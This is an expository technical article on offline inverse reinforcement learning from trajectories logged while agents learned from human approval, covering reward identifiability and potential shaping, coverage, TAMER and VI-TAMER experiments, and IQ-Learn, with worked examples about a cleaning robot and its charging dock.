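# Offline inverse reinforcement learning from stored trajectories after interactive human feedback

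## Rewards, policies and stored trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent was trying to achieve from a record of how it behaved. The result is a reward function, which gives each step a number measuring how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. In offline IRL, only a fixed log is available, so nobody can run the agent again, try a new action or ask the people involved more questions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some typical users, including a labour economist with data on which job offers workers took and a health researcher with data on physicians' treatment decisions.

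Most work on IRL assumes that the log came from an expert. But a log can also come from an agent that a person was teaching by approving or disapproving of its actions. Such a log records the agent's whole history, including its failures, as it improved from a clumsy start. The person had a goal in mind throughout. How much of that goal can be recovered from the stored trajectories once the person has left depends partly on mathematics that holds for every kind of log and partly on what a learner's log contains and lacks.

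### A robot and its charging dock

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

A simple example is a cleaning robot with two states, on the floor and at its charging dock. In either state it can stay or move, and moving always takes it to the other state. Its owner wants it at the dock, so the reward is 1 for each step on which it stays there and 0 otherwise. Each run produces a trajectory, which is a recorded sequence of states, actions and next states, such as (floor, move, dock, stay, dock, stay, dock). A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

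The agent aims for a high discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1, inclusive. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Learned policies are myopic when γ is at or near 0 and far-sighted when it is near 1.

The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards, and the Q-function Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stays at the dock forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so under the best policy V(dock) = 10. From the floor, the robot needs one unrewarded step to reach the dock, so Q(floor, move) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it stays on the floor for one step before moving, Q(floor, stay) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E averages over the possible next states s′.

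A robot that always took the action with the higher Q would leave the floor every time. An observer would learn that moving beats staying, but not whether it wins by 0.9 or by 900. Many IRL methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are only more likely:

π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b), with the sum running over all actions b

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

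The last line is the soft Bellman equation. It has the same form as before, but V is now a smooth approximation of the maximum of Q. The three lines imply log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so action frequencies reflect how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. Kang derives this model in two ways. In machine learning, the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. In econometrics, it always picks the best option after a private random shock has shifted the appeal of each one. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so no log of states and actions can distinguish them. For the robot, the equations give a 67% chance of moving when it is on the floor and an 84% chance of staying when it is at the dock.

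Some agents violate this assumption. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if an agent acts greedily, or greedily except for an occasional random action, its policy shows which action is best but not by how much.

### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the IRL problem in its standard form: given optimal behaviour observed in an MDP, find a reward function that the behaviour optimises. They also identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any log. A reward of 0 for whatever the expert did and −1 for anything else also fits, an example from Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline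 Inverse RL*. Ng and Russell chose among these rewards with heuristics, preferring small, simple rewards that separate the expert's action from the next best one by a wide margin, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the analyst and not from evidence about the expert.

The soft-optimal model gets rid of the all-zero reward, which would make the robot choose at random. A larger family survives. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had shown that one can add to the reward the difference in an arbitrary function of the state, a "potential" Φ, without changing the best policy. This is potential shaping. The soft version has a short proof, which Kang gives in full. Define a new reward

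r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

and try Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) as its Q-function. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, it comes out of the log-sum, and Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then

r̃(s,a) + γE[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′)] + γE[Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s),

which is Q̃(s,a), as it should be. The equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̃ is the right Q-function for r̃. And Q̃ − Ṽ = Q − V, so the policy is the same. (Some papers write the potential with the opposite sign. The family of rewards is identical.)

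With Φ(floor) = 0 and Φ(dock) = 10, the robot's numbers come out like this:

| State and action | Next state | r | Q | r̃ | Q̃ | Probability under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor, stay | floor | 0 | 9.84 | 0 | 9.84 | 0.33 |
| floor, move | dock | 0 | 10.53 | −9 | 10.53 | 0.67 |
| dock, stay | dock | 1 | 11.53 | 2 | 21.53 | 0.84 |
| dock, move | floor | 0 | 9.84 | 10 | 19.84 | 0.16 |

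The two rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, although someone who saw only r̃ would conclude that the owner wants the robot out of the dock. r̃ gives 10 for leaving the dock and −9 for arriving. A round trip from the floor therefore earns −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 from the moves, so the robot gains nothing by going in and out.

The robot's reward has four entries, but its policy supplies only two independent numbers, one per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Two numbers therefore remain free. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that in general one number per state stays free, however long the log is, and prove that shaping accounts for all of this freedom. Setting the free numbers to zero gives the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which always fits but only describes the behaviour.

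Extra information can resolve the ambiguity. The method GLADIUS assumes that the reward of a reference action is known. Cao and colleagues instead show that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors is usually enough to determine the reward up to an additive constant. For example, Q equals the reward for a myopic robot with γ = 0, so on the floor it would stay or move with equal probability under r, but would move only about once in 8,000 steps under r̃. The two rewards can therefore be distinguished quickly from the myopic robot's log, which is impossible from the far-sighted robot's log alone.

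The ambiguity doesn't matter while the environment stays the same, because every candidate reward yields the same behaviour. It can matter when the environment changes. Suppose something blocks the way out of the dock, so that "move" leaves the robot where it is. Under r, the robot stays and charges. Under r̃, it collects 10 for every attempt to leave. Every attempt fails, so it keeps pushing against the obstacle forever, for a discounted total of 100.

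In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) made this argument in general form and tested it. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, inferred a reward from its demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. When they restricted the reward to depend on the state alone, the ant learned to crawl and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and the original running policy scored −59 when reused unchanged. The restriction therefore helped a great deal, but the ant still scored less than half of what it could with the true reward. The restriction also assumes that the task's reward doesn't depend on the action, which is false for the robot's reward for staying at the dock.

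*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old one's, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any value.

### Demonstrations, evaluative feedback and comparisons

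A person can supply demonstrations, evaluative feedback or comparisons. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the log contains what they did. Evaluative feedback is approval or disapproval of an action the agent has just taken; TAMER, for instance, trains a robot on this signal. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two trajectories or parts of trajectories.

Each of these leaves a different part of the reward undetermined. Demonstrations by a soft-optimal expert leave at least the shaping potential undetermined, as the robot showed. Comparisons can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the owner compares one step of staying at the dock with one step of leaving it. Staying is worth 1 and leaving 0 under r, while staying is worth 2 and leaving 10 under r̃, so the owner's answer rules out one of the two rewards. But if the owner sees only complete runs that begin in the same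 state, instead of single steps, the potential adds the same amount to both totals and the comparison can't distinguish r from r̃.

Skalse and colleagues prove general versions of both claims, which imply that a fallible judge can be more informative than a perfect one. If a judge errs more often when two options are close, the error rate shows how far apart they are, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only their order. The result requires unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the errors, so it gives an upper limit that real data may not reach.

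With evaluative feedback, the agent chooses its actions and a person reacts to them. The feedback therefore covers mistakes that no competent demonstrator would make, but not actions the agent never tried.

### Learning from a fixed log

Offline learning uses only a fixed log, with no new interaction with the environment or the person. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. The analyst often does not know this policy.

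The simplest way to use such a log is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the logged action from the logged state and infers no reward. With only a few states, this means estimating the probability of each action in a state by dividing the number of times the agent chose that action there by the number of times it visited the state. With enough data, these ratios converge on the behaviour policy, provided that a single policy generated the log. Cloning does not distinguish better actions from worse ones, so the cloned policy performs about as well as the original.

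Improving on the logged behaviour, or inferring a reward from it, requires evaluating different behaviour. A new policy would meet different situations from those in the log, and this mismatch is called distribution shift. An online agent corrects a wrong estimate by acting on it and seeing what happens, but an offline learner cannot do this, so its errors go uncorrected.

Two definitions make the mismatch measurable. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

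d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with the sum running over all times t from 0

The support is the set of states and actions for which this number is above zero. Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that a method needs to evaluate. A common measure of coverage, C, is the largest ratio of the best policy's occupancy to the behaviour policy's occupancy over all states and actions.

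Suppose the robot starts every run on the floor. The best policy moves once and then stays at the dock, so its occupancy is 0.1 on (floor, move) and 0.9 on (dock, stay). A robot that acts at random has occupancies of 0.275 and 0.225 on the same pairs. The ratios are 0.36 and 4, so C = 4. If the logged robot had never reached the dock, C would be infinite.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when the log includes rewards, the amount of data sufficient for a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to C, and that if C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. The log only has to cover one good policy, not every possible one. But *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute C exactly from a log, because C depends on the policy the analyst is looking for.

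Gaps in coverage make the reward harder to infer in two ways. If a state never appears in the log, there is no behaviour there to explain, so its reward is largely unconstrained. If the agent never took an action in some state, the action's consequences there are unknown, and the term E[V(s′)] in the soft Bellman equation depends on them. One response is to compute the set of all rewards that remain possible, as Lazzati and colleagues do.

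### What a learner leaves behind

An expert's log comes from one competent policy, so its data quality is high, meaning that the behaviour is close to what the person wanted, but its coverage is narrow. A taught agent's log has lower data quality and wider coverage.

A learner's log mixes early failures with later successes. The closest well-studied example is in *D4RL*, a collection of datasets for offline learning by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020). For several simulated robots, they trained an agent to a middling level of skill and saved two kinds of log. The "medium" log holds runs of the half-trained agent, while the "medium-replay" log holds everything in the agent's memory from the start of training up to that point. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) reports that, for a one-legged hopping robot, the average return was 1,422 in the medium log and 467 in the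 replay log, but the best single runs were almost equal, at 3,222 and 3,193. The replay log therefore contains good runs among many bad ones.

Stored trajectories that include failures are useful for some purposes. Failures show what bad actions lead to, which an expert's log seldom does. A method that evaluates actions can also join the good parts of different runs, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues call stitching. Behaviour cloning cannot do this, and it averages the failures in with the successes. However, the agents that generated these trajectories learned from a numerical reward, and a person's approval may guide an agent's learning differently.

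A learner's log has uneven coverage. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how stored experience clusters first around the starting region and later around high-reward trajectories. For an agent taught by a person, the later experience presumably clusters around the route the person approved of. Away from that route, the log contains less data, mostly from the period when the agent performed worst.

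The biggest problem for IRL is that the policy changed while the log was growing. Suppose the robot moved to the dock on 30 of its first 100 visits to the floor and on 90 of its last 100. Pooling these visits gives a rate of 60%, which describes neither the early policy nor the final one. Under the soft-optimal model, that rate implies a gap in Q between moving and staying of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The final policy alone would give 2.20, and the early policy alone would give −0.85, as if the owner preferred the robot to stay on the floor.

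In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can recover in this situation in principle. In their model, the learner sees its own rewards, but the observer sees only the learner's behaviour. They first assume only that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do well at naming the best action in a state by simply assuming that it is whatever the learner did there last. But the observer cannot reliably estimate the sizes of the rewards, because for any estimation method there is a no-regret learner on which the method keeps making errors for ever.

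A stronger assumption is that the learner's choices are soft-optimal for an estimate of Q that converges to the true Q quickly enough. In a one-state problem, the observer can then recover the reward from the plain action frequencies if they know how random the learner's choices are and what the rewards add up to.

Other methods treat changes in the policy as evidence of the reward, because a learner improves in the direction of higher reward. These methods require detailed information about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer has the learner's internal parameters at every stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only trajectories, but assumes a particular learning algorithm with a known, small step size. An agent taught by a human is a harder case, because the size and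 direction of each policy change depend on when the teacher chose to react, which a log of states and actions does not record.

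## TAMER: a policy learned from human approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for teaching an agent through human approval and disapproval instead of a programmed reward. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it just did and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

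### How TAMER turns ratings into actions

The agent keeps a model, H(s,a), of the rating that the person would give to action a in state s. At every time step, it goes through the same loop:

1. The agent reads the rating h that the person has given since the previous step, for example +1 or −1. If there is no rating, it leaves the model alone, because a silent person may have stopped paying attention.
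2. If there is a rating, the agent computes the error, h − H(s,a), for the action it just took, and adjusts the model to make the squared error smaller.
3. The agent observes its new state and takes the action with the highest H.

Knox and Stone used a linear model, H(s,a) = w·f(s,a), where f is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared error then gives

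w ← w + α(h − w·f)f

where α is a small step size. If every state and action has its own entry, this becomes H ← H + α(h − H), so each rating pulls the prediction part of the way towards itself.

In the cleaning robot example, let α = 0.5 and every prediction start at 0. The robot happens to stay on the floor and its owner presses −1, so H(floor, stay) falls to −0.5. Moving now has the higher prediction, 0, so the robot moves. The owner presses +1, and H(floor, move) rises to 0.5. After these two presses, the robot leaves the floor every time.

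The agent didn't need to try actions at random, because disapproval lowers the predicted approval for an action until another action has a higher prediction. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for their tasks. However, once the person approves of an action, the agent usually repeats it instead of trying the alternatives, even if one of them is better. In each state, the log therefore tends to contain a few rejected actions, followed by many repetitions of the first accepted one. The agent is also greedy, so the soft-optimal model that many IRL methods rely on is wrong for it.

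People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in a fast task a rating may refer to an action several steps back. TAMER therefore divides the credit among recent steps according to how likely each is to be the one the person meant. Knox and Stone tested this on "mountain car", in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so each rating counted towards three or four actions.

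Nine people also trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. An earlier method that also learned during play needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that searched directly for good policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

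Under TAMER, the same action should earn the same rating however skilled the agent has become. *Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) describes a different method, COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues based on their finding that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. In COACH, a rating is therefore treated as an advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so praise for a good action should fade as the action becomes routine.

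### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

TAMER uses only the predicted immediate rating, without adding up future ratings. In effect γ = 0, so H is both the reward function and the Q-function. The justification is that the person has already looked ahead when giving the rating. For example, an owner approves when the robot leaves the floor because the dock comes next, so the robot doesn't have to work that out again.

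Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, were the first to point out that other researchers who trained agents on human ratings had also used low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. Values below 0.9 are rare with a programmed reward. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead counted for 13% of its value.

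Knox and Stone attribute this to people praising more than they punish. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative ratings in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

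A far-sighted agent can exploit this generosity by going round in circles. Suppose the task ends at a goal three steps away, and each step towards it earns +1. There is also a two-step loop that earns +1 and −0.5 in turn, perhaps because the person praises the agent for heading the right way and scolds it more mildly for turning back. The two options are worth

route: 1 + γ + γ²

loop: 1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²)

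| γ | Value of the loop | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| 0.99 | 25.38 | 2.97 |

When the discount factor γ is above about 0.89, the agent earns a higher return by looping forever than by reaching the goal. At γ = 1, the loop's return is infinite, so no finite bonus for reaching the goal could exceed it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It can arise because a person's praise, unlike rewards derived from a shaping potential, need not cancel out over a loop.

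A myopic agent still takes effort to train. At γ = 0, the first step of the loop and the first step of the route are both worth 1, so the agent has no preference between them. It leaves the loop at the next step if any other action there has a predicted rating above −0.5. The person therefore has to make the right action the highest-rated one in every state along the route, which Knox and Stone describe as micromanaging the agent.

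### VI-TAMER and the gridworld experiments

Knox and Stone first tested the problem with stored data. They took 19 models of human ratings from the earlier mountain car sessions and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 of them did at γ = 0.99. The agents collected more predicted praise than before but failed at the task. However, the original trainers had been teaching a myopic agent, and they might have rated a far-sighted one differently.

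Checking this required a far-sighted agent that could learn from a live trainer. VI-TAMER fits H in the same way as TAMER but treats it as a reward and plans ahead with value iteration, which repeatedly updates every state's value:

V(s) ← max over a of [H(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of each. VI-TAMER therefore needs the transition probabilities in advance, along with a list of discrete states short enough to go through repeatedly, about 40 times per action in these experiments. Both are easy to supply for a small simulated maze, but neither is available for a robot in a house. A fixed log records the consequences only of actions that the agent tried.

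The task was a gridworld maze of 30 cells in which the shortest path from start to goal takes 19 moves. Volunteers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a cartoon robot frog to find water, pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each person an agent with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped once the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

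In the episodic version, each arrival at the goal ended an episode, and the agent's calculations excluded anything that happened afterwards. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor (γ). Success fell steadily as γ rose. Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a chart, but their significance tests imply that the agent reached the goal all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. Even with such small groups, the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006), though the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be.

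The trainers' ratings suggest that praise was the cause. Of the 42 fitted models, 35 had at least one loop with a positive total. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had still created such a loop. Trainers also seemed to adapt to their agents. At γ = 0, everyone gave mostly positive ratings, but at 0.99 and 1, most people gave mostly negative ones. One trainer at γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

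The same ratings are much less harmful if the task continues after the goal. In the continuing version, the agent returned to the start when it reached the water, and its calculations included the praise from the next trip. In the example above, repeating the three-step route forever at γ = 0.9 is worth 10, compared with 2.89 for the loop. Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task raises the value of all policies equally, so uniformly generous ratings don't change which policy is best.

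With 20 to 23 trainers per group, the agent now reached the goal five times for 19 of 23 trainers at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The differences among the discount factors below 1 were not significant. Knox and Stone describe this as the first success at far-sighted learning from live human ratings.

The success depended on planning over the whole maze, which is impossible in most realistic tasks. When they replaced the full sweeps with a search that concentrated on states near the agent, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They again attributed this to praise, which gives visited states positive values while distant ones stay at their starting value of 0, so the agent prefers to remain where it has already been. They therefore recommended myopic learning for practical applications and left far-sighted learning in complex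 tasks as a research problem.

### What people's ratings look like in practice

In *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025) tested TAMER in a British primary school. They recruited 58 children aged 8 and 9 and analysed data from 53. The children taught a small humanoid robot either the French words for five body parts or how to tell from a word's article whether the word is masculine, feminine or plural. In each of 15 rounds, the robot chose one of three answers and the child marked it right or wrong. The robot then applied the TAMER update, with h equal to +1 or −1.

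The children's feedback was correct 89% of the time for body parts and 74% of the time for grammar. Tarakli and colleagues don't report how many questions the robots could answer by the end, so their evidence that the robots learned well is indirect. The two tasks seem to have differed a lot. With three possible answers and perfect feedback, a greedy robot needs at most three attempts at a question to find the right answer. Fifteen rounds allow three attempts at each of the five body parts, but an average of only two and a half at each of the six articles.

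Mistakes in the feedback slow learning but don't necessarily prevent it. If a child is wrong 26% of the time at random, a correct answer still earns an average of +0.48 and an incorrect one −0.48. That error rate is an average, though, and accuracy in the grammar task varied widely between children, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. A child one standard deviation below the mean was right only 45% of the time and would, on average, steer the robot away from the correct answers.

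The quiz was also an easy setting for TAMER. The robot waited for each rating, so it was clear which answer the rating referred to. An answer to one question had no effect on later questions, so the robot had nothing to gain from looking ahead. The study shows that young children can give usable ratings, but it doesn't test whether they can teach a task in which early actions affect what happens later.

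A person's standards can change during a longer session. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers would expect more as the agent improved, so the same action might earn praise early on and silence later. GUIDE uses a person's real-time numerical ratings directly as a reward at each step, but its results depend heavily on who is doing the rating. Its successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), addresses changing standards by converting the ratings into comparisons between pieces of behaviour from the same short time window. It compares only within a window because a score of 0.6 might mean different things at the beginning and end of a session, while two scores given moments apart probably reflect the same standard.

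*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines whether the bias towards praise is related to how a robot looks. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field's main theoretical lesson is that human feedback is not the reward of an MDP. This means that even a log of stored trajectories with every rating intact would not directly contain the person's reward function.

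### When the environment changes

A myopic policy can perform a task perfectly without containing any information about the task's purpose. Knox and Stone demonstrated this with the agents that had learned the continuing version of the maze. After training, they blocked the shortest path with an obstacle two cells below the goal, leaving a longer route open. They set the predicted rating to 0 for the two moves into the blocked cell, because the trainer had never judged those moves under the new conditions. Each agent then had 100 steps to reach the goal.

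At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found their way around the obstacle. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none did at values below 0.9. A fully myopic agent could get stuck if its trainer had always disapproved of turning back. Pushing against the obstacle, with a rating of 0, would then be the highest-rated action, and the agent would push forever.

Another test started the agents in ten cells away from the usual path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten, and agents with lower discount factors succeeded less often. This result is harder to interpret because agents with different discount factors may have explored those cells to different extents during training.

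Far-sighted planning helps only if the ratings contain information about the goal. A trainer who gives +1 for every step along a preferred path and −1 for every other step describes only the path. Several trainers reported using roughly this strategy, which may partly explain why more than half of the agents failed the blocked-path test even at γ = 0.99.

A few presses of the disapproval key may be enough to redirect a stuck agent while the teacher is present. After the teacher leaves, the agent needs another source of information about the goal. INFORM, a method from Tarakli's thesis, searches for one offline in the agent's stored experience.

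## IQ-Learn: a reward recovered from a value function

INFORM infers a reward offline with a modified version of IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning), which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) designed to imitate experts from a few demonstrations. IQ-Learn fits only a Q-function to the data, then computes a policy and a reward from that function with simple formulas.

### Replacing two alternating steps with one

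GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), the best-known earlier method, alternates between two steps. First, it trains a classifier to tell the expert's states and actions from the agent's. Then it retrains the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as a reward that is high where the expert goes more often than the agent. The retrained agent behaves differently, so it has to run in the environment again to produce new data for the classifier. GAIL therefore cannot work from a fixed log. For standard simulated robots, it needs about three million steps of interaction, according to Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Rethinking ValueDice*. Its reward is also temporary. As Kang points out, once the agent matches the expert perfectly, the classifier can't tell them apart and gives the same output everywhere.

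Methods of this kind solve a problem with two unknowns, a reward r and a policy π. They look for the r that maximises, and the π that minimises,

Eₑ[r(s,a)] − (Eₐ[r(s,a)] + H(π)) − penalty(r)

Here Eₑ is an average over the expert's discounted occupancy, Eₐ is the same average for the agent, and H(π) is the bonus for random choices in the soft-optimal model. Under a good r, the expert scores higher than the strongest competing policy, and finding that policy requires the retraining step.

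Garg and colleagues avoid the retraining by solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b)

For any choice of Q, the formula gives the one reward for which Q is the soft-optimal value function. The best policy for that reward is proportional to exp Q(s,a). Because Q determines both the reward and the policy, IQ-Learn can search over Q alone instead of over rewards and policies. For the cleaning robot, Q(dock, stay) = 11.53 and V(dock) = 11.70, so the formula gives 11.53 − 0.9 × 11.70 = 1, which is the reward its owner had in mind.

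### The objective, term by term

IQ-Learn chooses the Q that maximises

J(Q) = Eₑ[r(s,a)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − (1/4α)Eₑ[r(s,a)²]

where r is the reward computed from Q, s₀ is the starting state and α is a positive constant.

The first term is the average recovered reward on the expert's data. Without the second term, it would grow without limit as the rewards implied by Q increased. In the second term, V(s₀) is the highest discounted total that any policy could collect from the start under the same reward, including the bonus for randomness, and the factor 1 − γ turns this total into an average per step. Together, the two terms compare the expert's reward with the best achievable.

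The third term penalises large rewards, more heavily when α is small. Garg and colleagues show that this squared penalty amounts to reducing the χ²-divergence, a measure of the difference between the expert's occupancy and the learned policy's. Other penalties correspond to other measures, such as the total variation distance when rewards are limited to a fixed range.

IQ-Learn also proves that J has a single best Q when Q is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The proof doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network, and the paper's larger experiments all used neural networks.

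### The telescoping identity

A log may contain only a few starting states, so an estimate of E[V(s₀)] is fragile. Garg and colleagues found that training on it directly led to overfitting, because it adjusted V at those few states and nowhere else. They replaced it using an identity that holds for any bounded function V of the state and for the discounted occupancy of any policy:

Eₐ[V(s) − γV(s′)] = (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

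To prove it, write out the occupancy as a sum over time steps. The left-hand side becomes

(1 − γ)(E[V(s₀)] − γE[V(s₁)] + γE[V(s₁)] − γ²E[V(s₂)] + γ²E[V(s₂)] − …)

Each term after the first cancels with its neighbour. After T steps, the remainder is γᵀE[V(s_T)], which shrinks to zero as T grows because γ is below 1 and V is bounded.

In the robot example, changing the policy does not change the discounted total. V(floor) is 10.94 and V(dock) is 11.70. If the robot moves from the floor to the dock at once and stays there, the first step contributes 10.94 − 0.9 × 11.70 = 0.41 and each later step contributes 1.17, for a discounted total of 0.41 + 0.9 × 1.17 + 0.81 × 1.17 + … = 10.94. If the robot never leaves the floor, each step contributes 1.094, and the discounted total is also 10.94.

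The identity therefore holds for unskilled policies as well as expert ones, and for mixtures of policies, so the early failures in a learner's log are as valid here as its later successes. However, V must not depend on the action, all the policies must share the same transition dynamics and starting-state distribution, and a step at time t must be weighted by γᵗ.

In practice, training often breaks the last condition by drawing steps uniformly from the log. The sum is then close to (1 − γ) times the average of V over all visited states, as if every state were a starting state. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) had used the same identity in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* and deliberately treated every state as a starting state, reasoning that an expert should act well from any state. If a log keeps only every twentieth step, neighbouring terms are missing and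 the cancellation holds at best on average.

### Without the penalty, IQ-Learn is behaviour cloning

The identity has a surprising consequence, which Kang sets out. Apply it to the expert's own occupancy and substitute the result for the second term of J. The first two terms become

Eₑ[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − Eₑ[V(s) − γV(s′)] = Eₑ[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = Eₑ[log π(a|s)]

where π is the soft-optimal policy for Q. This is the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning maximises. The next states have dropped out, so these terms contain no information about what actions lead to.

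They also cannot determine the reward. Adding any function of the state to Q changes the recovered reward by potential shaping but does not change Q − V, so the likelihood stays the same.

For a fully offline log, the objective is therefore

Eₑ[log π(a|s)] − (1/4α)Eₑ[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²]

Only the penalty distinguishes between rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, and it favours the one with the smallest mean square on the expert's data. Kang stresses that this preference is built into the method and does not identify the true reward.

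The robot's reward can be worked out exactly in the limit of a very weak penalty, with a soft-optimal robot that starts on the floor. The second column gives its discounted occupancy:

| State and action | Share of the log | True reward r | Shaped reward r̃ | Reward with the smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor, stay | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| floor, move | 0.19 | 0 | −9 | −0.40 |
| dock, stay | 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 0.38 |
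| dock, move | 0.11 | 0 | 10 | −0.82 |
| Average squared reward | | 0.60 | 29.0 | 0.23 |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour. The penalty rules out the absurd r̃, but it is also lower for the recovered reward in the last column than for the true reward. The recovered reward is a reasonable guess here. If something blocked the way out of the dock, the robot would usually stay and charge, as its owner wants. But if someone locked the dock from outside, the true reward would make the robot indifferent between pushing at the door and waiting on the floor, while the recovered reward would give it a slight preference for pushing.

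A stronger penalty also distorts the policy, which then stays close to the expert's but may not equal it. The online version in practice applies the penalty to a mixture of the expert's data and the agent's. *LS-IQ* (2023) shows that IQ-Learn's rewards are then biased and its policy updates are inconsistent with the penalty.

### How the penalty brings in the dynamics

The penalty is smallest when Q(s,a) equals γV(s′), so it raises the Q-value of an action that leads to a valuable state. The policy can therefore reflect the consequences of actions, provided the data include the relevant transitions.

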